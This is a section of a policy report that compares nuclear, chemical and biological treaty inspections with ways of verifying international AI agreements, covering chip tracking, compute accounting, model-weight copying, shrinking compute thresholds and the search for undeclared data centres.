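Some inspections depend on surprise. Operators of nuclear fuel factories send the IAEA their operating data in near real time, and inspectors arrive on random dates with little notice. The operator has therefore committed to its figures before it learns which day the inspectors will check. The IAEA designed this system to cover every domestic transfer of material, although its inspectors see only some of them. The agency can also visit two plants at about the same time to prevent a state from moving the same material between them so that inspectors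 count it twice.

Enrichment plants raise the secrecy problem discussed in the previous section. Inspectors need to know whether a plant is enriching uranium beyond its declared level, but the design of its centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching, is sensitive. At plants that declare a level of 5 percent or less, the agency's inspectors visit the centrifuge halls at short notice. They can look around, measure radiation and take samples, under arrangements that protect the technical details.

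Safeguards agreements limit how much routine inspection a state has to accept. The limit is 50 person-days a year at a reactor and at least 450 at a plant with more than a small amount of plutonium or of uranium enriched above 5 percent. A person-day is one inspector's presence for up to eight hours. These limits let inspectors spend most of their effort at the plants where a loss of material would matter most and be hardest to detect.

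### What inspectors missed in Iraq

All these checks begin with what the state declares. Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding any diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections did not include.

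Checking the declared fuel more carefully would have made little difference, because routine inspectors had access only to agreed points in declared facilities and to the related records. A 90 percent detection probability at those points does not help detect cheating in the building next door. The agency could already ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason, and the state had to agree to the access.

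In 1993 the agency began reforms so that it could verify whether declarations were complete as well as correct. These led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can accept on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement. States that accept it must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and let inspectors go to more places. Inspectors who are already at a declared site for an inspection can ask to see other buildings there with as little as two hours' notice. Elsewhere the minimum is generally 24 hours. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, since traces of material may remain after someone has removed the equipment.

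The protocol doesn't let inspectors search a whole country. The agency may not "mechanistically or systematically" verify everything a state reports under the protocol, so it visits selected locations or goes where it needs to resolve a question. States can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets and information that would help others build weapons, as long as inspectors can still do their work. The agency's governing board must approve sampling across a wide area in advance.

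Wider access can also reduce checking at declared plants. If the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity in a state with the protocol, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. It may then relax some of its checks at declared plants. For instance, a state with no secret enrichment plant would need longer to make a weapon from diverted fuel, so inspectors can check the fuel less often. For the 31 states that had comprehensive safeguards but no additional protocol in 2024, Energy Jobline (2025) reports the narrower finding that declared material remained in peaceful activities.

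By the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. That is an average of a little over two per location, but the number varies between sites as different as a small laboratory and a plutonium plant.

These figures also depend on states continuing to cooperate. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. Inspectors still had access to its declared plants until June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked some of them and the IAEA stopped its inspections. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA's November report to its governing board, says the agency had been unable to check Iran's stock of enriched uranium for five months. Its goal was to detect a loss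 of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. The agency estimated that the stock included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

The agency had lost continuity of knowledge at the damaged plants. The old seals and records could no longer show where the material had been, so returning inspectors would have to establish the size of the stock again. Iran had also announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the attacks began, and in November the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was.

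### Inspecting a chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers an industry with far more sites than nuclear inspectors have to check. Most of the chemical sites have never been involved with weapons. Inspectors could not feasibly measure everything that goes in and out of them, so the convention sorts chemicals and plants by how useful they would be to a weapons programme.

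Chemicals in Schedule 1, such as sarin and mustard gas, are weapons or close to it, and have few peaceful uses. States may make them only in very small amounts for purposes such as research, medicine and protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could serve as weapons or as ingredients for them but that industry does not make in large quantities. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a gas that armies used in the First World War and factories now use in bulk to make plastics. A fourth class covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals above certain amounts, because many of these plants could switch to making something dangerous.

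States must declare their relevant chemicals and facilities every year, according to *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections. Schedule 1 facilities get the closest attention, followed by Schedule 2 plants, and inspectors visit only a selection of plants in the two lowest classes. To limit the burden on each country, the convention caps yearly inspections in those two classes at three plus 5 percent of the number of such plants, and never more than 20. A country with 100 such plants would receive at most eight inspections a year and a country with 1,000 would receive at most 20, so the share that inspectors can visit falls from 8 percent to 2 percent.

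In November 2025 the OPCW (2025) approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, in a budget that set aside about €33 million for verification in 2026. It had planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025, 130 of them at plants in the fourth class. There are several thousand declared plants, so inspectors can reach only a few percent of them in a year.

States set these numbers in a budget decision that includes no significant quantity or target detection probability. The numbers alone are not enough to determine how likely inspectors are to find a violation of a given size. The Indian delegation to the OPCW objected to the lower figure for 2026, arguing that 241 had been the earlier practice and would have fit within the same budget limit.

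To guard against hidden sites, the convention also lets any member state demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, although it can shield unrelated secrets. This is formally the widest access in any of these treaties, but states have been reluctant to use it because they would have to accuse another government openly and might be wrong.

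### Who does the inspecting

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compares inspection regimes using an Alva Myrdal Centre database at Uppsala University of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for bilateral ones. Mutual inspections are hard to organise among many parties, and other states are less likely to dismiss an institution's findings as politically motivated.

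Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Examples include the nuclear agency's cameras and seals, and the test-ban treaty's network of 337 facilities for detecting nuclear explosions. States in bilateral treaties could rely more on their own satellites and other intelligence. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with such monitoring, and all seven that forbid concealment, come from bilateral treaties.

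Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw on this record to propose a new international organisation for a future AI treaty. It would continuously monitor signs of computing, such as electricity use and chip exports, and send inspectors to the largest facilities or wherever something looked wrong. They note that challenge inspections tend to go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They therefore propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation.

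The proposal came out of a two-day research event. The comparison counts which arrangements states chose but doesn't measure how often those arrangements caught violations. An automatic trigger would also need a threshold, and the plutonium example shows how hard it can be to choose one that catches real violations without constant false alarms. Staffing is a problem too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies.

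### The biological treaty

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

In the 1990s, members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would put defence research and commercial secrets at risk without catching determined cheats. Supporters thought even imperfect visits would make cheating harder, as they do for chemicals, but the negotiations collapsed after the rejection.

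A physical difference between chemical and biological weapons helps explain why their treaties differ so much, even though Vaynman and Volpe scored them similarly. An army needs tonnes of chemical weapons to use them on a battlefield, so inspectors can concentrate on the chemicals and plants that could supply that much. Biology has no obvious equivalent of the significant quantity, because living organisms multiply. A laboratory can destroy its stock before an inspection and grow a new one within weeks from a sample small enough to fit in a freezer.

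## How compute and model weights differ from physical material

Model weights are more like a biological sample in a freezer than like plutonium, because anyone who holds one copy can make more. AI chips are closer to plutonium, because inspectors can find and count them. Computation is an activity that chips perform, and it ends when the job does. How far a verifier can borrow the methods of nuclear inspectors therefore depends on which of the three it is checking.

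| | Plutonium | AI chips | Computation | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an inspector count it? | Yes, by weighing and sampling, with some error | Yes, one by one | Only from meters or logs that ran at the time | The size of a file, yes; the number of copies, no |
| Does use consume it? | Yes, in a reactor or a bomb | No | Yes; nobody can save an idle hour for later | No |
| Can anyone copy it? | No | No; a factory has to make another | A second run can repeat it, given the same code, data and settings | Yes, perfectly and within minutes |
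| Can an inspector reconstruct its past use? | Partly, from residues, seals and records | Barely; a chip keeps little trace of old jobs | Only from records that someone kept | Barely; copying a file leaves it unchanged |

### Chips and the hours they run

Counting chips is easier because so few companies can make them. Harack and colleagues point out that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and that TSMC of Taiwan dominates chip manufacturing. A verifier can therefore start counting at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is so narrow. A state might still build a secret chip factory, but Harack and colleagues observe that the more money and skilled labour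 it puts into known factories, the less it has left for hidden ones.

Baker and colleagues compare chips with the other inputs to AI development by how specialised each one is and how much physical space it takes up. A verifier who tracks a specialised resource sees less unrelated activity. Chips do well on both counts. Algorithms are fairly specialised, but both algorithms and datasets take up almost no space. Electricity supply is large and visible but less specific to AI.

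The count has to be kept up to date, though. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If that rate had held for several years, the last twelve months of sales would account for about 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold, so a register one year old would omit most of it.

Even a perfect register of chips shows only what they could be used for, since the same chips can train models or serve customers. Harack and colleagues describe computation as "universal and fungible", meaning that any suitable chip can do a given calculation and the result does not show which chip did it. Chips are also not used up by computing, so inspectors learn little from an inspection about what the chips will do the following day.

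Counting chips remotely adds another weakness, which is that one device can impersonate another. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that report their location by replying to servers around the world, which use the delay to estimate how far away the chip is. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key. Nobody can copy the chip without a factory, but someone who extracts the key can make another device answer in its place.

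An operator can't save an idle chip-hour for later, so the total number of chip-hours is finite. This allows a kind of bookkeeping that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of its jobs, the verifier checks the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At the speed assumed earlier in this report, a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 9.3 million chip-hours. If the verifier can confirm what the chips did for 14 million of those chip-hours, the remaining 7.6 million are too few for a run of that size. But the developer could spread the run over two quarters and use 4.7 million unexplained chip-hours in each. As with slow diversion of plutonium, the verifier has to add up the unexplained amounts over time.

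Computation leaves no physical traces like those nuclear inspectors look for in environmental samples. The heat disperses, new jobs overwrite the chips' memory, and the finished weights don't record how many calculations produced them. An old electricity bill might show that the chips were in use, but if nobody logged what they were doing, no later inspection can recover it. Inspectors could still uncover much of Iraq's enrichment programme after the Gulf War, whereas monitoring of computation has to be in place before a violation starts.

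### Copies that leave no gap

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds

or a little over 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter it would take 27 minutes. The copy would also fit on an ordinary drive. Baker and colleagues, in a calculation about storing logs, use a price of $90 for a drive that holds two terabytes.

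A material balance can't reveal that someone stole model weights by copying them. The developer starts the year with one file, declares no receipts or shipments, and ends the year with one file, so the amount unaccounted for is zero. Better instruments would help detect a plutonium theft, but they don't help here because copying leaves the original file complete.

The verifier can instead monitor the routes by which data could leave the data centre. Harack and colleagues describe a digital perimeter, a boundary that data cannot cross without the verifier noticing. The simplest version cuts the data centre off from all outside networks, while others record the traffic or encrypt it. The perimeter works only if inspectors have confirmed that the hardware inside has no other way to communicate and that staff can't carry data out.

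Restricting the flow of data also helps. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting a group of, say, 128 chips to the outside world by a link that is fast enough to deliver text to users but too slow for the chips to join a large training run elsewhere. Such a link would also slow a thief. At 10 megabits per second, copying the one-terabyte model would take more than nine days, and a thief who hid the stolen data in 1 percent of the traffic would need about two and a half years. Harack and colleagues warn that someone could in principle hide data in the last digits of timestamps or other numbers, which a verifier would normally take for noise.

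Another option is to encrypt everything that leaves the data centre with two keys, one held by each side. A copied file is then useless without both keys. The two sides need to guard only two short keys instead of a terabyte of data, but the keys are data too, and an intruder may steal them. In 2025, Harack and colleagues wrote that no civilian AI data centre was believed to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities.

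Proving deletion is harder still. Inspectors who watch workers cut up a missile know that one fewer exists, but if they watch an operator wipe a drive, they know only that this drive no longer holds the file. To prove that a model is gone, the developer would have to show that no other copy exists anywhere. A perimeter can support that claim if it was in place before the training run began and nobody has breached it since. It can't do so for models older than the perimeter, and developers have no realistic way to recall weights they have published.

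A hidden copy is also more useful to a cheater than a hidden weapon, because it can replace all the copies that the state gave up. But the damage is limited because weights are useless without chips to run them. Holding a one-terabyte model in memory takes about 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and serving millions of users takes far more. Controls on chips could therefore prevent a stolen model from being widely used even when nobody can find the copy, though they would help much less against a small group that needs only one running copy.

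### Why a fixed compute threshold loses meaning

Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as it is today, but 10^25 FLOP will train a more capable model, because developers keep finding better algorithms and training data. Each year they need less compute to reach a given level of capability, so a cap set just below the compute needed for a dangerous model will eventually permit that model.

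How long this takes depends on the rate of progress, which researchers estimate in quite different ways. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6.

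The weak point is k, which the researchers could estimate from only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama. Llama 2 implied a fourfold fall each year, while Llama 3.1, the family they trusted least, implied a 20-fold fall. With statistical error included, the estimates ranged from no progress to a 50-fold fall.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined how quickly later models matched capabilities that earlier ones had already reached. It fitted a line through the most compute-efficient models at each point between 2023 and 2025, and included the gains from post-training, the fine-tuning that follows the large training run. Anson Ho warns in an informal essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that such lines are often based on a handful of models. He found published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold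 a year and offered his own best guess, which he said might change from day to day. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower figure, but it tracked the cost of running models on standard tests, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed, and a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

| Source | What it measures | Reduction per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
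| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | About 3-fold | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute of leading models | About 6-fold (1 to 50) | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | All training compute, including post-training | About 10-fold (2 to 50) | 12 months |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, including post-training | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

Suppose negotiators cap training at 10^25 FLOP because they are worried about a capability that currently takes 10^26. On any of the central estimates in the table, developers could reach that capability under the cap within about two years. This is difficult to correct for in advance because the rate of progress is uncertain. Lowering the cap threefold each year would be too slow if the true rate were tenfold, and would block harmless work if it were less than threefold.

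*The Closing Window* (2026) describes two consequences for monitoring. Regulators have to lower the threshold for the clusters they already watch, and dangerous training becomes possible on small clusters that nobody watches. The run of 10^25 FLOP that would take 4,000 chips a little over three months could take about 150 chips three years later if progress is threefold a year, or four chips if it is tenfold. Small clusters matter more if developers can combine them for a single run, a possibility that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines. *The Closing Window* concludes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough for dangerous training.

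That extrapolation may be too steep. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it needed. At that scale, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they judged that the ones they hadn't tested would add less than another factor of ten.

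They attribute most of the remainder to improvements that help more as training runs get bigger. The main one was the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If the same holds for newer improvements, someone with a few chips will benefit much less than a company with thousands. The compute needed for a dangerous model might then fall quickly at first but more slowly as it approached the scale of a small cluster.

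This is somewhat reassuring for a verifier, but the evidence is thin. The largest model in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the researchers extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also left out most of the gains from better data and post-training, which Ho thinks may explain much of recent progress. A verifier therefore can't safely assume that small clusters will remain harmless. Harack and colleagues design their verification schemes to work even if algorithms improve rapidly.

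### Building on an earlier run

Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of BERT, the model it was distilled from, and took 3 percent as much compute to train. Both models were small by today's standards, and the savings may differ for frontier systems. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, so a verifier has to consider distillation in addition to the general decline in compute requirements.

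Fine-tuning starts from the weights of an existing model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is less than 10^23 FLOP, or at most about 40 chips running for a little over three months. A developer with a stolen or published model therefore gets the benefit of a very large training run without using the chip-hours that would have revealed that run.

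Both methods depend on someone having trained the original model, so a cap that every developer obeyed would still limit what the methods could achieve. The cap works less well if a strong model already exists. Regulators could count the compute used to train the original model towards the total for any model built from it, but the verifier would then need to know which models each one was built from, and chip counts and power readings don't show this. It may be especially hard to establish for distillation, which requires only the original model's answers, because a developer might collect those as an ordinary customer.

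A finished model can also do better on hard problems if it computes for longer before answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate way around training thresholds, because it raises capability without extra training compute. Inference still takes chip time, so a verifier could look for unusually heavy use. But the paper warns that this test would become outdated too, as models need less compute for the same quality of answer.

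### Records that a verifier can check exactly

Unlike the operator of a plutonium plant, an AI developer can make a complete record of a computation at the time, keep it secret, and later prove to a verifier that it hasn't changed. The developer does this with a cryptographic commitment, which uses a standard formula called a hash function to turn a file of any size into a short code, often only 32 bytes long. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same code.

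During a training run, the developer could save the weights at regular intervals, together with the code and data used in between. It would calculate a hash of each saved package and send only the hashes to the verifier, who learns almost nothing from them. Months later, the verifier picks an interval, and the developer produces the package in a secure data centre that both sides trust. If the package gives the same hash as before, the developer hasn't changed it since. The verifier can then rerun that part of the training from the weights saved at the start of the interval, to see whether it produces the weights saved at the end. Later sections discuss how many intervals the verifier needs to check.

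Nuclear inspectors can also check fuel factories against figures submitted in advance, but they can't make a reprocessing plant repeat last year's work. Their measurements always carry some error, whereas comparing two codes shows exactly whether they match.

Re-execution is less exact, because running the same program twice doesn't always give the same result. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result, and chips working in parallel may not keep to one order. Baker and colleagues illustrate a related problem with a system that cannot store any number above 127. If it adds 127 and 50 and then subtracts 50, it gets 77, because it caps the first sum at 127. If it combines the 50 and the −50 first, it gets 127. They list six such obstacles for inference, including deliberate randomness and rare hardware faults, and find a fairly simple remedy for each. For instance,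 the developer can record the random numbers and do all the arithmetic in whole numbers. But these remedies take preparation, and a developer that hasn't prepared can blame any mismatch on rounding.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data from a large model's use adds only about 0.01 percent to the cost of running it. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, since the records may include patients' medical details or classified documents, and some AI companies let customers choose to have no data retained. Baker and colleagues consider several compromises, including deleting records after a few days, letting large customers keep their own, and storing only a sample that the verifier selects from the codes without seeing the contents. Each of these leaves the verifier less to inspect. Once a record is deleted, for example, the verifier still has its code, but nobody can rebuild the record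 from it.

Commitments also don't show that a record is true or complete, because a developer can commit to a false log or leave a job out. Rerunning the logged work may expose false entries, but it can't reveal a job that was never logged. Harack and colleagues therefore propose that network equipment trusted by both sides create the codes automatically from the data passing through it. Inspectors would have to check that equipment thoroughly, because a hidden circuit could let traffic bypass it. Harack and colleagues think existing hardware could come close to what is needed, but they know of no system that does all of it.

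### Whether digital activity is harder to verify

Harack and colleagues reject the common view that digital activity is inherently harder to verify than physical activity. They point out that much of the world's commerce already relies on cryptography to confirm identities and protect messages. This shows that the mathematics is dependable. But a bank and its customer both want their connection to be secure, and cryptography protects them from outsiders. It lets the customer confirm that they have reached the bank, but not check what the bank's computers do with the data afterwards. This limit matters in arms control, where the party under suspicion owns the computers.

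Physical cases also differ from one another more than the common view assumes. Biological weapons are physical but very hard to verify, because a small sample is enough to make more. Model weights are similar, since one copy is enough to make others. Computation on known chips, by contrast, uses large, countable hardware for a finite number of hours, and a verifier with the right equipment already in place could check a declared job more exactly than an inspector can weigh plutonium. If the same job runs on undeclared chips, the verifier gets no codes or logs and has to rely on the methods used against secret factories, such as supply tracking, intelligence and whistleblowers.

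Harack and colleagues also argue that AI is much easier to verify than cyber weapons. Someone can write a cyber weapon on a few hundred dollars' worth of hardware, while in 2025 even a moderately important AI system cost at least tens of millions of dollars to train. That difference depends on training staying expensive. If compute requirements fell tenfold a year, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $100,000 in three years, even if chips got no cheaper.

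## How much hardware and how many sites must be in view

Inspectors can count chips, but a verifier is unlikely to be able to monitor all of them. Harack and colleagues left open how worried a verifier should be if a flawless system covers 80 percent of a party's hardware and nothing covers the other 20 percent. For a cap on training compute, we can answer much of that question with simple arithmetic.

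Monitoring 80 percent of a developer's hardware would catch about 80 percent of violations only if they occurred at random across it. That roughly describes a careless developer whose staff start an oversized run on whichever chips happen to be free. A deliberate violator chooses where to run the job. Harack and colleagues plan for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, which follows the rules only where it might get caught. It would use the unmonitored 20 percent, where the system could not detect the violation even with more inspectors or better logs in the other 80 percent.

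The checks on the monitored hardware are still useful, since without them the violator could use every chip it owns. But once cheating on those chips has become unattractive, the verifier gains more by monitoring more chips than by examining the same ones more closely.

### What the hidden chips could do

A finite number of hidden chips can do only so much computing in a given time. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a party owns 100,000 chips and that each does useful training work at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. This is a plausible rate for an H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit of computing power. The time needed for a forbidden run is

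time = size of the run ÷ (number of hidden chips × speed of each chip)

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the whole cluster about 29 days and the 20,000 chips outside the system about 145 days. With 95 percent coverage, only 5,000 chips would be hidden, and the same run would take them 19 months.

| Size of the forbidden run | All 100,000 chips | 20,000 hidden (80% coverage) | 5,000 hidden (95%) | 1,000 hidden (99%) |
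|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 35 hours | 6 days | 29 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 14 days | 58 days | 289 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 145 days | 19 months | 8 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 289 days | 4 years | 16 years | 79 years |

Monitoring 80 percent of chips can be adequate or nearly useless, depending on the size of training run that is banned. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would ban training runs above a set size: 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in two. At 10^27, a violator that hid a fifth of its chips would have to keep the run secret for four years. At 10^24, it could finish in a day and a half. Even 99 percent coverage would give the verifier less than a month to notice a run at that threshold.

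Percentages can also mislead, because the time a hidden training run takes depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. About 7,900 chips can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is 8 percent of the hardware of a party with 100,000 chips, but 0.8 percent for a party with a million. A fixed percentage of coverage also becomes less adequate as the total grows. Epoch AI estimates that chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year. If a party's stock grew at that rate and the verifier kept covering 80 percent of it, then a year later the hidden 20 percent could finish the 145-day run in 58 days. An agreement would therefore do better to limit the amount of unmonitored computing power than its percentage.

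The times in the table are rough. A violator would take longer than shown because chips break down and need time for other work. But many chips calculate about twice as fast when they store numbers less precisely, so a cautious verifier would halve the times. The cap is of little use against fine-tuning an existing model, which may need only a few dozen chips.

### Proving that nothing else exists

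The calculation depends on the number of hidden chips, which by definition nobody has counted. A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving it lacks one is much harder. Harack and colleagues compare the latter to proof by exhaustion in mathematics, which establishes a claim by ruling out every other possibility.

With chips, a verifier can approximate this by accounting for every one that exists:

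unaccounted chips = opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported − chips confirmed in place − chips confirmed destroyed

Accounting for chips works like the material balance at a nuclear plant, but without the measurement error, because chips can be counted individually. The errors come from false or missing records. Inspectors would also need to see broken chips before the owner scraps them. Otherwise a developer could report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere.

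Production records give a count of chips that is independent of the declared total. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories worldwide are needed to make AI chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips use. A verifier could therefore check the reported number of chips against the amount of memory sold. Custody tracking follows each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a known data centre.

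If tracking works, new chips cannot go missing unnoticed, so the verifier only has to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began. The count of those older chips is then the least reliable figure in the verifier's inventory. Scher and Thiergart recommend that governments start tracking existing chips and their resale well before any agreement, since there may be no reliable way to reconstruct where the chips went later.

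### How many chips are missing now

Epoch AI has already made a public attempt at such an account. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, its data cover 20.2 million advanced AI chips and trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for, and uses that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

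The limit is too loose to be reassuring. A million H100s working together could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days. One party is unlikely to secretly hold all the missing chips, but the count cannot rule it out. The uncertainty in the count is also as large as the remainder. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI corrected an error in April 2026 that had inflated the "other" category by around a million H100-equivalents, about 5 percent of the world total. It had failed to subtract the chips of one company, the cloud provider Oracle. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. In a separate project limited to large facilities, Epoch AI had located data centres holding only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips.

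Chips can escape a system of controls through smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). That was about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

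Epoch AI's estimate combines two kinds of evidence. The first is a list of alleged diversions from indictments and news investigations, totalling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI adjusted this total for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It had to guess how much smuggling went undetected, and its central assumption was that a quarter of diverted chips are detected, with a plausible range from a tenth to four-fifths. The second kind of evidence comes from the Chinese resale market, where Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each might handle and got about 700,000. Some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, and the second method borrows heavily from an earlier estimate by the think tank CNAS, so the agreement between the two results is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

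Online resale listings and official trade records can both point to chip smuggling. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it warned that the data were probably unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs analysis is meant to find such mismatches, which suggest smuggling but do not prove it.

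According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own checks of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show where the chips went.

These figures are an uncertain guide to a future agreement. Smugglers hide chips from American export officials, but the Chinese government may know about them and could declare them if it joined a treaty. The estimate also leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese customers rent through the cloud, usually legally. A verifier that counted only the hardware on a party's territory would miss that computing. Still, a verifier that estimated China's total from legal imports and domestic production would have missed about a third of the chips, leaving coverage below the 80 percent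 in Harack and colleagues' question.

### Finding an undeclared data centre

When chips are missing from the count, the verifier can look for the building that houses them. How well this works depends mostly on the building's size. *How to Catch a GPU* considers a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and could fit into 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

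Smaller sites are harder to recognise, and there are more of them to check. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. By 2023 estimates, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 MW, which is enough for 100 H100s. These estimates cover only buildings known to be data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as the smallest of them.

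The evidence for a limit near 10 MW comes mainly from one program that classifies satellite images. In its test, it recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better with secret methods, but they may also face harder cases, because the program was not used to look for deliberately disguised sites. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is actively hiding them. At the rate used in the table, a site of that size could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 to 289 days.

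Wasil and colleagues list ways to defeat each search method. A state could bury the data centre and pump its heat into a large body of water, or build it inside a power station, where heavy electrical equipment attracts no attention. It could buy the hardware through shell companies or make the chips domestically so they never pass through customs. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so military sites might have enough power without drawing on the public grid.

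Hiding a large data centre under the sea is possible but difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It would need 150 to 200 MW, which existing submarine cables could supply, and the sea would cool it. Maintenance would be the main obstacle. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Technicians could not easily reach the hardware to replace a cable, so the operator would have to install many spare chips and connections.

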